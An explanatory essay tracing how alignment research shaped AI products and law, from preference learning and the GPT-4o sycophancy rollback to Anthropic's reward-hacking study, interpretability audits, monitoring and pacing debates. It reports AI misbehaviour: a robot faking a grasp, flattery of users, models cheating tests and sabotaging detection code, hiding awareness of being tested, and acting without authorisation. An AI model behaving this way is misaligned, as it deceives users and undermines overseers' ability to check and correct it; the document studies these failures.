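With scores of 2 for A and 1 for the alternative, the predicted chance that people choose A is about 73%. If they actually choose A nine times in ten, training widens the gap between the scores from 1 to about 2.2.

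After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time, a simulated robot could do a backflip. But because the method teaches a program to do what its judges approve of, the program can learn behavior they don't want. In another trial, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it.

OpenAI later applied the method to its language model GPT-3, using about 40 contractors to compare answers. Long Ouyang and colleagues described the result, InstructGPT, in 2022. The contractors preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The extra training for even the largest version took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default for its business customers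 in January 2022. When it launched ChatGPT that November, it said it had used the same methods with slightly different data collection.

This case passes all four tests. Christiano and Leike co-wrote both the 2017 and 2022 papers, OpenAI named the method when it launched ChatGPT, its engineers implemented what the research proposed, and GPT-3 provides a comparison. OpenAI adopted the method without needing a request from regulators or the press.

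It is less clear how much adopting the method helped alignment. Some researchers complain that it mostly made chatbots easier to sell and so sped up the race to build stronger ones. Christiano accepted in 2023 that it had probably sped up AI somewhat, but defended the work as a basic step researchers needed before tackling harder problems.

### What researchers knew about sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In December 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested for it by putting an invented user's biography before each question. On questions about philosophy and language research, the largest model's answers matched the user's presumed view more than 90% of the time.

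Mrinank Sharma and colleagues tested five assistants in October 2023, including OpenAI's GPT-4, and found sycophancy in all of them. They found a likely cause in the training data, where people comparing two answers tended to favour the one that agreed with the user. Two months earlier, Google researchers had shown that extra training on simple artificial examples reduced the problem.

OpenAI therefore had access to a test for sycophancy, a probable cause and a partial remedy well before 2025. Its Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, also had "an entire section" against sycophancy, according to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who spoke to Fortune.

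### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, this change and others had each looked beneficial, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

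An invented example shows how that can happen. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer, which users really do prefer, scores 0.6 and 0.9. If feedback counts for 20% of the total, the honest answer has the higher total, 0.74 to 0.66. If it counts for 40%, the flattering answer has the higher total, 0.72 to 0.68.

The table shows what OpenAI's checks found before the launch.

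| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
| Safety tests able to block a launch | Mostly aimed at malicious users |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the launch process |

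OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Managers had to choose, and they put favourable numbers ahead of a few testers' unease. Ali and colleagues had interviewed ethics staff who described much the same disadvantage in arguments with product teams.

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong with GPT‑4o. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, which counts as an engineering change. It also promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement rather than a measurement.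 OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also promised changes to training and system prompts.

The bad release led OpenAI to adopt such a test within about a week, which the papers had not done in more than two years. But the earlier research probably made the response quicker, because it had already given OpenAI's staff a name for the fault and ways to measure it.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 that August, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% on its own test. It also removed GPT-4o, the more sycophantic model, from ChatGPT, but restored it for paying customers within days because many of them missed it.

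### Lawsuits over harm to teenagers

GPT-4o was also the subject of a lawsuit. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT about suicide. In August his parents sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had designed the model to foster dependence and had rushed its safety testing. He died two weeks before OpenAI released the update that it withdrew in April, so that update cannot explain his death.

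Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, had faced a similar case since October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer.

| Date | Legal or political pressure | Product change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Link to a suicide helpline, stricter filters for minors and a reminder after an hour's use |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | Separate model for teenagers |
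| August–September 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI | Parental controls, with alerts to parents when a teenager seems to be in acute distress |
| October 2025 | OpenAI and other chatbot companies face a federal inquiry | ChatGPT's main model retrained to respond better to distress |
| November 2025 | Character.AI faces lawsuits and regulators' questions | No open-ended chat for under-18s |

Character.AI announced its teenage model a few days after the Texas families sued, and said it had already been developing it for a month. Their suit therefore can't have prompted the work, though Garcia's might have. The company attributed its later ban on open-ended chat to news reports, questions from regulators and its own review. A judge had refused to dismiss Garcia's case that May, which must have made the financial risk look more serious. In January 2026, the company and Google, a co-defendant,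 agreed to settle with several families.

The link is closer for OpenAI. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and it introduced parental controls within five weeks. It also said it would send some sensitive conversations to models trained with "deliberative alignment", a method its researchers published in December 2024 that teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before answering. So the lawsuit probably led OpenAI to use an alignment method more widely. In October the company added emotional reliance, which its researchers had been studying since at least the spring, to its standard pre-release tests.

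### Reward hacking at Anthropic

Anthropic adopted one alignment method without a death or lawsuit prompting it. The method addresses reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the intended task. Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, described the problem with colleagues in 2016. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) includes tests for reward hacking, so the company was already checking for it before its best-known study of the subject appeared that November.

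In that study, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model documents about ways to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks from Claude's training. One trick was to end a program early with a signal that all its tests had passed. Once the model had learned to cheat, it began to misbehave in other settings. It tried to sabotage code for detecting reward hacking 12% of the time when asked to work on it.

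The most effective remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It went on cheating, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, apparently because the model no longer learned to associate cheating with being malicious. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) had published a related technique a month earlier in *Inoculation Prompting*. They asked for bad behaviour in the training prompts so that a model would be less likely to show it when nobody asked.

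Anthropic then used the technique in high-risk parts of the training of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and as a backup in Claude Mythos Preview, according to company risk reports cited in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026). The technique thus went from research to a deployed model within a few months. How much it improved Opus 4.6 is unknown, because measuring that would require an otherwise identical model trained without it.

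*Conditional misalignment* (2026) later reported a weakness in this kind of training. The experiment trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on insecure code, with an instruction to be a "malicious, evil assistant" in every example. The resulting models still misbehaved under some harmless system prompts, so the training had partly hidden the problem instead of removing it.

Africa and Holmes tried to close this loophole by replacing the English instruction with an invented token that users cannot type, and deleting the token before release. In one open model trained on reckless sports advice, typing the original English instruction produced misaligned answers 32% of the time after an earlier version of the technique and 0.1% of the time after theirs. But their method failed on sycophancy and harassment. They tested it on research models, so it doesn't yet count as a change to a deployed system.

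### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into English. One copy of the model writes a description of the numbers, and a second copy tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstruction, so the descriptions have to carry information about the numbers, but nothing in training directly requires them to be true.

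Anthropic used the tool to audit Opus 4.6 before releasing it. In some tests, the descriptions indicated that the model had recognised it was being tested but didn't mention this in its answer. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere.

According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic now uses tools of this kind as the basis for monitoring deployed models, though the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Lindsey's team has shifted from seeking a full account of how neural networks work towards research that could help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for human or automated readers to check.

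Another monitor, used by Anthropic, draws on research from other organisations. After each reply, Anthropic asks Claude to assess whether the conversation involves misuse. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) credit earlier work on models that monitor themselves, including papers from OpenAI and an article by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated as potentially harmful, and 94% of the most serious, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with that classifier, not with confirmed cases of misuse. Since June 2026, the method has also detected large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

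Companies that employ alignment researchers do not always follow their advice. These researchers had warned developers not to reward or punish a model for its written reasoning, because the model could learn to hide its intentions. Redwood Research reported in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that a technical error exposed about 8% of such reasoning to the scoring system during the training of Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic wrote in its risk report on Mythos Preview that errors in its processes did not pose significant safety risks at that level of capability, but that the standard of rigour they reflected would be insufficient for more capable models.

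Anthropic also introduced a 24-hour alignment review before staff could use Mythos Preview widely as an agent inside the company, according to *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis by the security think tank IST. Such a review makes sense if an unsafe model could do damage before any customer has access to it.

### How voluntary frameworks became law

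Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within eight months. Unlike most principles documents, all three named specific dangers, tests for them and steps to take if a model failed.

Companies could still change their commitments at will, as Google had changed its AI principles. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards were inadequate, partly because competitors had made no such promise.

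By then, lawmakers had made some of these practices compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and a code of practice sets out one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
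|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Those posing "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Safety framework | Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish one, follow it and review it yearly | Signatories must write one, follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office |
| At release | Publish a report on the model, with a summary of risk assessments from the larger developers | Send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards |
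| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | Under the Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Alignment research clearly influenced the European code and SB 53. The code requires developers to assess the risk of losing control of a model, which few people outside the field discussed a decade earlier. SB 53 requires large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally, and it protects employees who report serious dangers.

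SB 53 mostly requires companies to follow the frameworks they write themselves. A developer may weaken its framework, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 doesn't set a score that every model must reach, so a company with a demanding framework may have to do more engineering work than one with a vague framework. That gives companies an incentive to make their frameworks less demanding when they revise them.

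### Anthropic delays a training run

In November 2026, Amodei announced a precaution that these rules did not require in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay. He also proposed that governments regulate the speed of AI development.

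That is probably accurate about the decision itself, but according to Anthropic, incidents reported that summer had increased discussion of slowing down. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes these cases, in which Claude models acted without authorisation on real computer systems during security tests. The company tightened its containment and monitoring in August. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. The delay is consistent with their concern, but they had not asked any company to stop alone.

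Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic gave anything up by delaying. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage on a discussion forum, where one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception.

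Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit, estimated the effect using a model of AI progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports a median delay to dangerous capabilities of only two to three days, but notes that the model probably underestimates the delay slightly. The delay is short because other research continues during the six weeks. Anthropic's second measure, an experimental wait of 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research, would cause a longer delay if the company kept it up.

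| Measure | Milestone | Median or rough delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
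| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | "Intelligence explosion" | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

The other figures come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement with Lifland on the general scale is not independent evidence.

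Lost days are also an incomplete measure of a pause meant to improve safety. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix a weakness that would have let someone steal the new model, the delay will have been worthwhile even if it changes no forecast. The decision is closest to a product decision, and any engineering change will depend on how staff use the time.

### Where the comparison with earlier debates fails

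Alignment researchers at Anthropic can ask a colleague to change a training prompt, whereas the philosophers who argued about trolley cases had to persuade carmakers, and Buolamwini had to embarrass software companies from outside. This access explains much of the researchers' influence, but it comes from working for a company that pays them, controls what they publish and can move them to other work. Redwood Research could criticise Anthropic's errors freely, but it depended on the company to disclose them.

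Capabilities also change faster. The Gender Shades researchers could repeat their test on the same photographs 15 months later and still get useful results, but a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning may become less informative with the next release. Lindsey notes that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Zhang and colleagues expect self-assessment to become more informative as models improve, because a more capable model is also a better judge of its own conversations. That advantage depends on the model reporting honestly, which is one of the things alignment researchers are trying to ensure.

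The most serious difference is in whether developers can learn from accidents. Uber rewrote its software after one death, and OpenAI could withdraw its update. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that developers must succeed on the "first critical try" at aligning a system capable of taking over, because nobody would be able to try again after a failure. If he is right, the routes that worked best for cars would not help prevent an AI takeover, the most important danger.

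Researchers can still learn from smaller failures. The unauthorised actions of 2026 gave Anthropic real incidents to investigate, and MacDiarmid and colleagues deliberately produced a misaligned model to study. Researchers disagree over whether lessons from a weak model will hold for a much stronger one that can recognise a test. Nobody has evidence from models that strong, which is a reason for caution but does not show that experiments on present models are worthless.

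### Views on where to invest

Amodei thinks a company can influence its competitors by example, in a "Race to the Top" where they adopt its published safety methods and copy practices that attract good staff. When people join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He has seen this process closely, but he is also defending his company's strategy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic speeds up the race to superintelligence in order to lead it, and that even its standards are "woefully inadequate".

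In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, was less hopeful about jobs at AI labs. He imagined a company in a hurry, with perhaps ten employees who care about the danger and have little power. They could use only measures that need few resources and little cooperation from colleagues. On this view, outside researchers should develop methods that such a group could apply quickly. Self-assessment is a good example because it adds only a short instruction and a brief answer to a conversation the model has already processed.

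Researchers also disagree about which papers are worth writing. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) explain why their team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole models and turned to problems where experiments could show whether a method helped. Lindsey's team made a similar change. Work that produces quick results could displace ideas that need ten years, and even learning from preferences took five years to reach ChatGPT.

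Evaluations give companies a target, but they can be misleading. Richard Ren and colleagues found in *Safetywashing* (2024) that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general ability, so a company can report progress on safety when it has only built a stronger model. They recommend measuring properties that do not improve automatically with scale.

Amodei and Mowshowitz mostly agree on law. Both want regulation in addition to liability, because lawsuits alone would not make AI safe, and both want companies that comply with a safety law to remain open to claims for harm. Lifland supports Amodei's proposals for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators with nearly the same access as employees, but thinks reducing risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable.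 The disagreement between Amodei and Lifland depends largely on how soon researchers will know how to align a superintelligent system. Lifland doubts they will know within a year or two, even with AI doing much of the research.
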